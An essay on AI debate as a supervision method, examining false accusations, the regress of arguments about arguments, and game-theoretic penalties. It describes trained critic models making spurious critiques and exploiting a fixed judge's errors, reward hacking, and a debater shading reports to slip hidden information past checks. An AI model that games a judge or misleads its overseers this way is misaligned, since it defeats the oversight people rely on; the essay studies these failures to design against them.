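# False accusations of manipulation in AI debate and the regress of arguments about arguments

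## How AI debate works and what an accusation does in it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for the supervisor to check unaided. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and each earns its reward by winning the verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Developers teach AI systems what people want partly by having people rate their behaviour, but a rating is of little use when the rater cannot tell a sound answer from one with a subtle flaw. OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury. Jurors who could not have done the analysis themselves may still be able to tell which expert has the better argument.

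AI debate gives each debater a strong motive to attack the other, so accusations are a large part of what a judge hears. An accusation here is a claim that the opponent's argument is wrong or misleading. It can itself be false, and the judge, who needed help in the first place, has to decide whether it is.

### The rules of the game

In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner under a simple instruction, such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

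Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice answers that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge's feeling of certainty is a poor signal of when to stop, because the judge could have felt certain after Bob's first move and certain of the opposite after Alice's reply.

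The debaters in this exchange follow a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones, rather than listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. A debater who abandons the line, for example by suddenly proposing Hawaii, loses. This keeps debates short enough for a person to read. Irving and colleagues argue, by analogy with complexity theory, that a limited judge could in principle settle far harder questions by judging debates than by checking answers directly.

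The proposal in "AI safety via debate" depends on its central claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, the hope is that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The paper states that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

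The evidence in "AI safety via debate" was thin, as the paper acknowledges. In its one machine experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate. But the debaters could not misreport a pixel and had no language for accusing each other, so the experiment did not test false accusations. An informal game with human players came closer to testing them. Two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They could say anything, but each could also reveal one pixel, which was guaranteed to be genuine. A player who accused the other of lying about a colour could therefore prove it, but most disputes that people would want AI systems to argue about offer no such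 proof.

### Why the scheme relies on accusations

A second debater is useful because the judge may miss flaws in an argument unless someone points them out. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the intended mechanism as zooming in. Each debater picks out a flaw in some piece of the opponent's argument, then a flaw in the defence of that piece, until the dispute is simple enough for a person to settle.

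Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge misses without that help in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a study of 369 people. They had language models write debates about detective stories, with one side arguing that the real culprit was guilty and the other blaming an innocent suspect. They then regenerated one side's speeches to include a manipulation, such as a logical fallacy or needless jargon. Pooled over all the debates, the manipulation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), and only 30% of participants could identify that side afterwards. The 8.6-point figure may slightly overstate the effect, since the researchers kept only those manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models.

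The other side's speeches were the same as in the clean version of the debate, so nobody warned the judge about the manipulation. Participants who identified the manipulated side chose it less often than other participants did (48% vs. 63%), which hints that a true accusation would have helped. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, and someone who has just ruled against a side may be more willing to call it biased.

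The 2018 proposal relies on the opposing debater to warn the judge about manipulation. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading conduct when the other debater exposes it, even if the debate then ends without an answer to the original question. One exposed flaw should be enough to lose the debate. In competitive debate, a debater loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered, but in AI debate Alice may ignore most of what Bob said and attack a single point. If Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, Bob should lose. Irving and colleagues concede that the judge may be tempted to keep believing the powerful point. They prescribe the same remedy for the worst case they consider, in which a debater tries to take control of the judge's mind through the text itself. Statements should be short, so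 that such an attempt takes several turns and the opponent can win by pointing it out.

A developer could try to remove the hostility between debaters by rewarding both whenever both are honest. But no one has a definition of honesty precise enough to score, and two debaters with a shared reward could settle on the same lie. The scheme therefore depends on an opponent who is rewarded for exposing faults. These rules make a successful accusation very valuable and set no separate penalty for a false one, though a false accuser risks losing the debate if the judge notices.

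### Two kinds of accusation

Suppose the question is how long a pump takes to fill a 600-litre tank at 20 litres a minute. The proposer, the debater who offers an answer, works through four steps and arrives at 40 minutes. The critic, who argues against that answer, says, "Step 3 is wrong. 600 divided by 20 is 30," which the judge can check by doing the division.

Suppose the question is whether a town should replace an old bridge. The proposer says yes, opens with a fatal accident on the bridge, and mentions near the end that two inspections found it sound. All of the proposer's statements are true. The critic says, "This framing is meant to mislead you. My opponent wanted you frightened before you reached the inspections." To assess this accusation, which no calculation can settle, the judge would have to decide what a fair account of the bridge looks like, what the proposer was trying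 to do, and whether fear had influenced the judge's own opinion.

The pump dispute is at the object level because it concerns the question someone asked. In the bridge dispute, the debaters have moved to the meta level, where they argue about whether an argument, or an accusation against it, is fair. Their replies can stay at that level. If the proposer answers that the critic is only trying to make the judge distrust true evidence, the judge has a second claim of the same kind to assess. Irving and colleagues remark that flaws can have flaws of their own.

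The line between the two kinds is not sharp. If the proposer had left out the inspections, the critic could have produced them, and only the motive would have been in doubt. Some complaints about how an opponent argues can be tested exactly. In the protocol that Li and colleagues designed, the proposer breaks a claim into sub-claims, and the critic may either dispute one of them or object that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim stands if most of 99 published papers support it, and the proposer says that 50 do. One bad paper would overturn the majority, and the critic wins by showing this. The objection is about the argument's structure, and a calculation settles it, which is rarely possible for complaints about framing.

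Checking statements one at a time also fails to catch framing. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that a debater can reach a correct verdict with correct claims and still choose which claims to present, in what order and in what light. In their mathematical model, one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the other may challenge any single report, but a challenge succeeds only if the report is off by more than a set margin. A debater that shades every report slightly in the same direction can stay within the margin and keep a good chance of winning. Over many rounds, the shading conveys more and more information about something hidden that is not part of the question. An objection such as "Step 3 is wrong" would fail against every one of those reports, because the fault is in the pattern. Holland and colleagues therefore add a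 check for discrepancies that persist across rounds, which gives the judge more work. Their model measures how much information is conveyed, but not how far a human reader would be swayed.

Most experiments on AI debate measure the first kind of accusation because researchers can check it. A mathematics problem has an answer key, so a researcher can tell when a critic has attacked a correct solution. A false accusation of this kind, which alleges an error that the solution does not contain, is called a spurious critique. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used competition-style mathematics for this reason in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, and the critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is likewise assigned to present evidence against an answer. Other studies record only which answer the judge picks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through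 Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that people who read AI debates on unfamiliar science and technology went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. This result supports debate but does not isolate the effect of any accusation.

There is no answer key for whether a framing was meant to mislead, so we can only infer from these experiments how judges would handle accusations of manipulation. The inference seems fair about the judge's competence, since a judge who cannot tell whether step 3 is wrong is unlikely to do better with a claim about motives. It is less reliable about how persuasive such accusations are, because a judge might well be more or less wary of an attack on the opponent's honesty than of a technical objection.

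### Training against a fixed judge

Debaters learn to debate by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, describe one such system. (The RLAIF in their title is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means collecting reward by exploiting errors in how it is given.) One language model plays both debaters under different prompts. As proposer it writes a solution, and as critic it writes a critique of that solution. In both roles it first reasons in text that neither the opponent nor the judge can read. The judge is a smaller model that is frozen, meaning it learns nothing while the debaters improve.

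The judge votes eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward is *r*, its share of the votes, and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If the critic tries a second critique of the same solution, this one alleging an error that isn't there, and the proposer's votes drop from six to three, the critic's reward rises to 0.625 and training makes critiques like the second more likely. Whether the error exists affects the rewards only through the judge's votes. Even a true accusation can do harm in this set-up, because Kenton and colleagues have the judge rule only on the final answer, which can be right even if the solution skips a step.

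This form of debate differs from the original in a way that matters for accusations. Irving and colleagues stressed that nobody in their game has to lie, since each debater chooses what to argue and both may defend the same answer. A critic whose reward is 1 − *r* doesn't have that freedom. When the proposer is right, an honest critic would say so, but its reward would then be whatever votes the judge withholds from the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt telling the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode that instruction.

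In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, their team's plain-language post on the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, whose lies don't mean the protocol has failed as long as the proposer's answers are correct. On this view, a false accusation is tolerable until it starts to distort the verdicts the proposer learns from.

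The same post hypothesises that verdicts become less reliable because strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. Debate is meant to prevent it. But the critic learns from the same fixed judge as the proposer, and it gets no more reward for an accusation that wins because it is right than for one that wins because the judge misread it. Researchers call the second way of winning judge hacking. In 2018, Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive, but they argued that the opponent would point out the deception. Some versions of debate therefore add a rebuttal, in which the proposer answers the critic before the verdict, and the judge must then weigh that answer too.

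One question is whether a debater can win by making false accusations, since training would then strengthen that strategy over time. Another is whether judging accusations has the same faults as judging answers. Debate adds an opponent because the judge cannot reliably assess an answer alone, but the same judge must then assess the opponent's accusation.

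## The regress argument and the ways it can end

When Irving and colleagues remarked that flaws can have flaws of their own, they added that those flaws can have flaws too, and so on. They saw debate as the natural end of this series, since two debaters can keep poking holes in each other's arguments until the judge has enough information to decide. A sceptic can turn the same series into an argument against debate:

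1. The judge makes mistakes about arguments, and a debater can learn to exploit them.
2. An accusation against an argument is itself an argument.
3. So the judge makes mistakes about accusations, and a debater can learn to exploit those.
4. A reply to an accusation is an argument too, and so is an accusation against the reply. So the judge makes mistakes about these as well, however far the series goes.

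If the regress argument is sound, a debater who can fool the judge about a bridge can also fool the judge about whether the opponent described the bridge fairly.

Judges make mistakes that a debater could exploit. Liu and colleagues changed verdicts using only fallacies and needless jargon. Systematic errors matter more than random ones, because a developer could cancel most random errors by averaging over several judges. Averaging doesn't cancel systematic errors, and debaters tend to find them through training. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about AI systems that do safety research, argues that optimisation concentrates these systems' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Debaters rewarded for winning a judge's votes are under similar pressure. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, likewise warn that human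 biases can lead to systematic errors when people check AI systems more capable than themselves.

An accusation is also an argument. Argumentation theorists call it a meta-argument, which *Metadialogues And Meta-Arguments* (2006) defines as an argument about one or more arguments. But an accusation is usually narrower than the argument it attacks. In the pump example, the proposer asked the judge to accept four steps, while the critic asks the judge to look at one division.

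The regress argument is weakest in its step from arguments to accusations. A judge who errs about arguments will presumably err about some accusations too, but perhaps much less often. Many people who couldn't find the error in a ten-page proof on their own can see it once someone points to the line. So the strength of the regress argument depends on how the judge's accuracy changes from one level to the next, and on how the judge combines the levels into a verdict.

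### What depth does to accuracy

Suppose the judge rules separately on the answer, on the accusation against it, on the reply to the accusation, and so on for *n* levels. Each ruling is correct with probability *a*, the mistakes are independent, and every mistake flips the final verdict. One mistake makes the verdict wrong, and a second makes it right again by luck. The verdict is therefore correct whenever the number of mistakes is even, which happens with probability

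½(1 + (2*a* − 1)^*n*).

With *a* = 0.8 and three levels, the chance of no mistakes is 0.512 and the chance of exactly two is 0.096, so the judge is right 60.8% of the time. Each extra level of argument makes this judge less accurate. It would be right 80% of the time with one level, 68% with two and 50.3% with ten.

Adding levels does not make such a judge more accurate, even if the higher levels are easier. If accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99 over three levels, the verdict is still right only 73.5% of the time. This is because each level multiplies the verdict's margin over a coin toss by a number no greater than one.

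The arithmetic changes if the judge rules only on the last claim and lets that ruling settle everything before it. If the debaters have narrowed the dispute to a claim that the answer depends on, the verdict is as accurate as the judge is about that claim, which is 80% if the claim is as hard as the original question and 99% if it is easy. So depth helps only when claims become easier to check and the judge bases the verdict on the last one. The original proposal is designed to meet both conditions.

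### Ending on a claim the judge can check

The holiday debate was about Alaska and Bali, but after the last turn the judge only had to decide whether getting a passport in two weeks was soon enough, which is much easier than comparing the two places.

To see how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, *H*, that reads a statement and returns true or false. *H* has to be fast, in the sense that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and the model treats its rulings as correct. If one debater may supply an answer *x* to the question *q*, the system can settle questions of the form

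∃*x*. *H*(*q*, *x*),

which reads "there is an *x* that *H* accepts." These make up the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. A critic who may raise any objection *y* changes the formula to

∃*x* ∀*y*. *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

or "there is an answer that *H* accepts whatever the objection." A rebuttal adds another "there is", a further accusation adds another "for every", and the two keep alternating for as long as the debate lasts. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go is one example. In this model the regress is where debate gets its power, since every added level extends the range of questions that the same judge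 can settle.

Counting prime numbers shows how the levels shrink. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172, and Bob accuses her of miscounting. The judge has no time to count them all, so Alice must also say how many there are up to 512. If she gives the true figure, 97, her total implies that there are 76 in the upper half, where there are really 75, and Bob challenges that half. They repeat the process on each half that Bob challenges. After ten halvings they disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge checks it. Until then, the judge only has to add and subtract. If Alice had told the truth, Bob could still have accused her, but his challenges would always have led to a number she was right about.

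*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much of the debate such a judge needs to read. In its cross-examination technique, Alice writes out every step of a computation. Bob either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 for the location of the alleged error, and three for Alice's value for that step and its two inputs. If the step is sound, Bob's accusation fails and the argument ends. The paper proves that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only as the logarithm of the input's length.

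Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as only analogies, and newer theory has the same limit. Li and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still model human judgement as an oracle that answers any question with 0 or 1, and they count how few questions a debate needs to ask it. A confident tone has no effect on such an oracle. These theorems answer the regress argument if the debate reaches a claim that the judge will get right, but they don't show whether real debates do.

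### When the last claim is still hard

Debate may help only judges who already have some minimum ability. Irving and colleagues described such a threshold in 2018 but did not know whether people are above it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same point, citing a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell. Irving and colleagues worried mainly about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. A debate follows only one line of argument, so it may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

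Irving and colleagues tried the idea on an imaginary proof, thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The two narrow the dispute to a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has no idea what these are can still see that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept. Alice cannot then claim that the mistake is in another lemma, because she said that this was the *first* mistake. Her commitment rules out one kind of regress, in which an accuser replaces each failed accusation with a new one. Irving and colleagues still expected the example to make readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw, and the opponent might miss it.

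Some disputes, such as the one about how the proposer framed the case for the bridge, do not narrow to a single inference. Irving and colleagues observed that zooming in on one consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but they were unsure whether it works in general.

Even when every dispute ends in a small question, the debaters help choose which one. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tries to make debate work when the judge has blind spots. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, and that nobody knows which. The critic, Bob, may overwrite the judge's answers to any set of questions up to that fraction. If his opponent, Alice, can still win, her argument does not depend on any small set of judgements that might be mistaken.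 If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

It is hard to say what ε is a fraction of. A person might be wrong about 1% of the questions that people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer toward strange questions that the person would nearly always get wrong. A commenter on the post also pointed out that many of the questions that matter have no answer key, so it is unclear how anyone would measure ε. Someone in the discussion suggested raising ε until the system stops making useful progress and then reducing it a little, but this sets ε by what is practical rather than by what is safe.

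This problem of steering seems to me the part of the regress argument that does most damage to the complexity-theoretic answer.

A dishonest debater only needs to be able to make one accusation that the judge will evaluate badly.

### Which weaknesses survive the move up a level

Many of a judge's weaknesses have little to do with what a text is about. A judge who gives too much credit to length or a confident tone will probably do so whether the text defends an answer or attacks one. The same is true of a judge who tends to side with whoever spoke last. Moving to arguments about arguments doesn't change these weaknesses, and each new level gives one of the debaters another chance to speak last.

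Other weaknesses shrink because the accusation replaces a hard question with an easy one. A judge who cannot tell whether an economist's argument is sound can still check whether a quotation appears in the economist's book. The accusation "Step 3 is wrong" works the same way. So do complaints about how an opponent argues, if the judge can check them against the transcript, such as "my opponent said the opposite two turns ago."

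Accusations about intent may make the judge's task harder. The bridge debate began with a question about engineering and money, with at least two inspections as evidence. The accusation adds a question about motive, with little evidence except the speech itself. It also casts doubt on whatever the proposer says next, including the denial.

Judging an accusation of bad reasoning can take more expertise than judging the reasoning itself. Aikin and Casey (2023), in *On Halting Meta-argument with Para-Argument*, describe fallacies of meta-argument, which are bad arguments about other arguments. Suppose someone says that lions roar, and an objector calls this a hasty generalisation because lion cubs don't. The accusation is false, since "lions roar" describes what lions typically do and allows for exceptions, but it sounds like careful logic. To reject it, a judge has to know something about how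 general statements work, whereas judging the original claim took only a little knowledge of lions.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) measured whether judging gets easier at higher levels. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees and gave them multiple-choice exam questions, 64 for each of five tests. Some participants answered unaided. Others read two people's answers, including the working, and criticised them before giving their own. At the next level, participants also read two of these critiques and criticised those. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, accuracy rose from 66% unaided to 83% for critics, 91% for critics of critiques and 94% one level higher. The time spent on each question barely changed.

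People at the higher levels had more of other people's work to draw on, which could explain some of the rise in accuracy. To account for this, Wen and colleagues compared each level with a majority vote that used the same total effort at a lower level. By that measure, criticising critiques beat criticising answers by 4 points in mathematics and by between 0 and 2.6 points on the other four tests, where a single question is worth 1.6 points. Most of the rise therefore came from the extra work. When AI models wrote the answers and critiques, moving from the second level of criticism to the third lowered human accuracy in three comparisons out of four.

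AI judges gained little from the extra levels. One small model, Gemma 2 9B, found the right answer 13.6% of the time when both answers it read were wrong. The figure fell to 4.8% when it read two wrong critiques and to 2.7% one level higher. Current models are far stronger, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern of mistakes passing from one level to the next. More importantly, nobody in the study was trying to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues note that their critics, unlike debaters, are not in a zero-sum game. Honest critiques may well make the next judgement easier, but this is little evidence about accusations that a debater has learned to make because they win debates.

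### A debater who never stops

All of this assumes that the argument ends. In his post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski considered what happens if a losing debater refuses to let the argument end.

Demski makes the hopeful assumption that if an argument is bad, someone can explain why to the judge, and calls this explanation a defeater. A misleading accusation is a bad argument, so it has a defeater too, and so does any misleading reply to that defeater. A commenter objected that even if every real flaw has a simple description, the judge must still see that the description fits the argument in question. This leaves room for false accusations, which give simple descriptions of flaws that aren't there.

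Demski's own worry was that honest arguments may also have convincing but dishonest replies. A debater with nothing honest left to say can keep making such replies, and if each one persuades the judge until the opponent's next turn, whoever speaks last wins. Continuing is rational because an even chance of winning is better than certain defeat. Demski therefore proposed scoring each turn separately. A debater who appears to defeat the opponent's last statement would gain one point, and the opponent would lose two. The larger loss is meant to make conceding more attractive than a dishonest reply that the opponent will probably expose.

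Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that a debater who can keep replying doesn't necessarily win. If the honest debater's case breaks down into a finite tree of claims that ends in ones the judge can check, each challenge brings the debate one step closer to an end, where the judge rules for the honest side. But Shah argued that if every argument, honest or not, has a convincing reply, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty. Demski's scoring might even make matters worse, because the first player could lie and the second might concede for fear of losing two points to a dishonest reply.

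Demski answered with an example of a debater who refuses to examine the honest side's tree of arguments. Player 1 says that 2 + 2 is 4 and supports this with three smaller sums. Player 2 says that it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When Player 1 asks which of the three sums is wrong, Player 2 says that the error could take a long time to find, and invites Player 1 to look for one in Player 2's argument instead. If the debate then turns to Player 2's argument, it may go through a series of similar claims without ever reaching the bottom of the tree. Player 2's excuse is hard to dismiss, because an honest debater can also know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. Shah suggested making the debate examine both sides' arguments, which would double the work.

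By the end of the exchange, Demski had conceded that the scoring rule helps only under rather strange assumptions, and had added a note to the post. Demski still thought training could produce honest debaters in practice, because dishonest replies might be harder to find than honest ones, even if they always exist. Shah agreed that someone could make that argument. It is much weaker than a proof about equilibrium, though, because it depends on what training finds. Demski also accepted that sufficiently smart players would find the dishonest replies. If so, the protection would fade as debaters improve, which is when people would most need it.

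A developer can at least look for signs of trouble. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new statement still swings that opinion at the end of the debate, the method isn't working. Arguments that keep getting longer may be another sign. A commenter on Demski's post imagined a debate in which one side speaks for 10 minutes, the other needs 20 to explain why that was wrong, and the replies take 40 and then 80. In the prime-counting debate, by contrast, each exchange halves what is left to dispute.

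### Points of order

Theorists of argument met the same regress in discussions between people. In *Fallacies* (1970), Charles Hamblin treated a charge of equivocation, the use of one word in two senses, as a point of order. In a meeting, a point of order interrupts the business so that the chair can rule on how it is being run. Erik Krabbe developed the idea in *Metadialogues* (2002) and identified three problems with metadialogues, or dialogues about dialogues. First, it is unclear which criticisms belong to the ordinary discussion and which open a metadialogue. Second, each party needs a right to contest the other's moves, but also some defence against "nit-picking or completely unwarranted charges". Third, a discussion about the rules may lead to a discussion about the rules for discussing the rules.

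One of Krabbe's examples comes from an international whaling conference in 2002. The delegates stopped discussing whaling and argued about whether Iceland could return as a full member. They then argued about how to settle that question, and the chairman refused to hold a vote that Iceland might have won. Japan's representative asked to speak, the Americans shouted "No", and Iceland stayed out. The regress stopped at the third level because the chairman had the authority to stop it, and the quality of the arguments had little to do with the result.

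Krabbe proposes rules under which anyone who challenges the other party's last move has the burden of proving that it was not permissible. If the challenge succeeds, the other party withdraws the move. Otherwise the move stands and the challenger must return to the original subject. The loser is also penalized for the detour, which is an early version of a penalty for false accusation.

These rules do not stop the regress, as Krabbe admits. A party who is about to lose at one level can open another before the loss becomes apparent, much as Demski's dishonest debater does. A top level that nobody may challenge would end the regress, and Krabbe grants that it may work for machines, but "for humans such a limit has a ring of dogmatism." Krabbe advises anyone who meets such an opponent to abandon the dialogue. Developers of AI debate can easily impose a limit by capping the number of turns, but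 the cap gives one side the last word, so it works only if the judge can assess what that side says.

### Attacks on attacks

In computer science, Phan Minh Dung's framework represents such disputes formally as arguments connected by arrows, where each arrow runs from an argument to one it attacks. On the most cautious reading, an argument is accepted if nothing attacks it, or if each of its attackers is attacked by an accepted argument.

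The bridge debate needs three arguments:

- A: The town should replace the bridge.
- B: My opponent framed the case for A to mislead you.
- C: That accusation is false, because I mentioned the inspections.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C stands, B falls and A stands. Without C's attack, B would stand and A would fall. The outcome depends on whether C really answers B, since mentioning the inspections near the end may or may not have made the framing fair. The framework cannot settle this because it takes the attacks as given. In AI debate, the judge must first decide whether each attack is valid.

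Later frameworks allow people to dispute the arrows too. *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (Modgil) starts from the fact that people often use preferences to decide between conflicting arguments, although those preferences are also open to argument. *Computation in Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (Dunne, Modgil and Bench-Capon) defines the extended framework, which adds arrows from arguments to other arrows. *Encompassing Attacks to Attacks in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues, 2009) also lets an attack target another attack. Someone could now add D, "the order of the facts tells you nothing about motive", and aim it at the arrow from B to A. B would remain in the dispute but no longer count against A, although someone would still have to decide whether the arrow from D holds.

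These additions are convenient but not formally necessary. In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon showed how extended frameworks that include reasoning about values can be rewritten as ordinary Dung frameworks, and Baroni and colleagues gave a similar translation for theirs. Formally, then, a dispute about an attack can be represented as more arguments and more attacks between them. This supports the sceptic's premise that accusations are arguments like any others.

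The same formalism shows why the last word matters. In a chain where each argument attacks the one before it, the final argument stands, the one before it falls, and so on back to A, so A stands only if the chain has an odd number of arguments. If the chain never ends, the cautious reading gives no verdict on any argument. Dung's more permissive readings allow two verdicts, in which either all the odd-numbered arguments stand or all the even-numbered ones do. In an endless chain of accusations, the pattern of attacks favours neither verdict, which is the situation Shah described. Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues (2012), in *Computing with Infinite Argumentation Frameworks*, noted that researchers had left the practical uses of infinite frameworks largely unexplored.

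## When false accusation pays: game theory

A critic decides on one accusation at a time, even though a chain of accusations could in principle go on forever. It weighs what it gains if the judge believes the accusation against what it loses if the judge doesn't. A small model of that choice shows when a false accusation is worth making and how far a penalty can deter it.

### One accusation, worked through

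The model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. A critic knows whether an argument is faulty, and either accuses it of being faulty or concedes that it is sound. The judge examines the accusation and accepts it with probability *t* if it is true and *f* if it is false. The critic gains 1 if the judge accepts its accusation, loses *c* if the judge rejects it, and gets 0 if it concedes.

On average, then, a false accusation earns

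*f* − (1 − *f*)*c*,

which is above zero when *c* is less than *f*/(1 − *f*). A true accusation earns *t* − (1 − *t*)*c*, which is above zero when *c* is less than *t*/(1 − *t*).

If *c* is 0, the critic always accuses, as long as the judge is sometimes fooled. The judge then learns nothing from the accusation being made, because the critic would accuse a sound argument too. If 30% of all arguments are faulty, so are 30% of accused arguments. The judge can still learn from examining the accusation's content, and *t* and *f* describe how well that examination goes.

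For the critic to accuse faulty arguments and concede sound ones, the penalty has to satisfy

*f*/(1 − *f*) < *c* < *t*/(1 − *t*).

If the penalty is below this range, false accusations gain on average, and if it is above the range, even true ones lose on average. The range exists only if *t* is greater than *f*. With *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.25, it runs from 1/3 to 4. A penalty of 1 is well within it, so a true accusation gains 0.6 on average and a false one loses 0.5.

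Training can shrink the range, because a critic learns what persuades the judge. If *f* rises to 0.7 while *t* stays at 0.8, the range narrows to between 2.33 and 4. A false accusation now earns 0.4 on average under the old penalty of 1, so a developer who chose that penalty before training would have to raise it. Once *f* reaches 0.8, any penalty that deters false accusations also deters true ones.

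The table shows these ranges. Its last two columns show what happens if there is no penalty, so the critic always accuses, and the judge decides based on whether the accusation seems convincing.

| *f* | Penalties that deter only false accusations | Accepted accusations that are true | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 to 4 | 58% | 76.5% |
| 0.70 | 2.33 to 4 | 33% | 45% |
| 0.80 | none | 30% | 38% |

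In the first row, 300 of every 1,000 arguments are faulty, and the judge accepts 240 of the accusations against them. The judge also accepts 175 of the 700 accusations against sound arguments. So 240 of the 415 accepted accusations, or 58%, are true.

A critic that always accuses would also give a proposer in training less reason to prefer sound arguments. A sound argument then survives with probability 1 − *f* and a faulty one with probability 1 − *t*, so being right improves the proposer's chances by *t* − *f*. That is 55 percentage points in the first row of the table but only 10 in the second. With a penalty inside the range, sound arguments always survive and the difference is 80 points.

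In ordinary debate *c* is effectively 0, because a critic loses whether it concedes or makes an accusation that fails. It is therefore unsurprising that Kenton and colleagues could not prompt their critic to confirm correct solutions, or that critics may stop conceding during training.

Even a well-chosen penalty works only if the judge keeps checking accusations. If the penalty works, every accusation is true, and a judge who notices this may start to believe accusations without examining them. Then *t* and *f* are both 1, and the critic can accuse everything. To prevent this, the judge has to keep scrutinising accusations that are almost always right, which is tedious for a person.

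### Why listening cannot hurt a rational judge

Suppose the judge knows the critic's strategy, the share of arguments that are faulty, and how often true and false accusations seem convincing. The judge can always ignore the critic. If 30% of arguments are faulty, a judge who does this upholds every argument and is right 70% of the time. A rational judge departs from this policy only when doing so raises expected accuracy, so the critic cannot push the judge's average accuracy below 70%.

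When *f* is 0.25, a convincing accusation is true 58% of the time, so the rational judge accepts it and reaches 76.5% accuracy. When *f* is 0.7, a convincing accusation is true only 33% of the time, so the rational judge upholds the argument and stays at 70%. A judge who still accepts convincing accusations falls to 45%, far worse than with no critic. Accepting convincing accusations and rejecting them give equal accuracy when *f* is about 0.34.

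Real judges can fall below the 70% floor because staying above it requires them to know how often this critic fools them and then overrule their own conviction. This is even harder for a frozen AI judge, because its habits were fixed before the critic learned what persuades it. A developer could estimate *f* on questions with known answers and discount the judge's votes accordingly, but the estimate would go out of date as training continued, and it might not carry over to questions whose answers aren't known.

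The floor also depends on the proposer behaving as it would without a critic. Developers hope that the prospect of accusations will make proposers more careful, but a proposer might also abandon correct answers for wrong ones that are easier to defend. If that raised the share of faulty arguments from 30% to 40%, with *f* at 0.7, even the rational judge could do no better than 60%. Listening to the accusations still would not hurt the judge, but it would have done better without a critic.

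### Paying the critic to concede

Instead of punishing failed accusations, a developer could reward concessions. If conceding earns *v* instead of 0, the critic compares each accusation with *v*, and the range becomes

(*f* − *v*)/(1 − *f*) < *c* < (*t* − *v*)/(1 − *t*).

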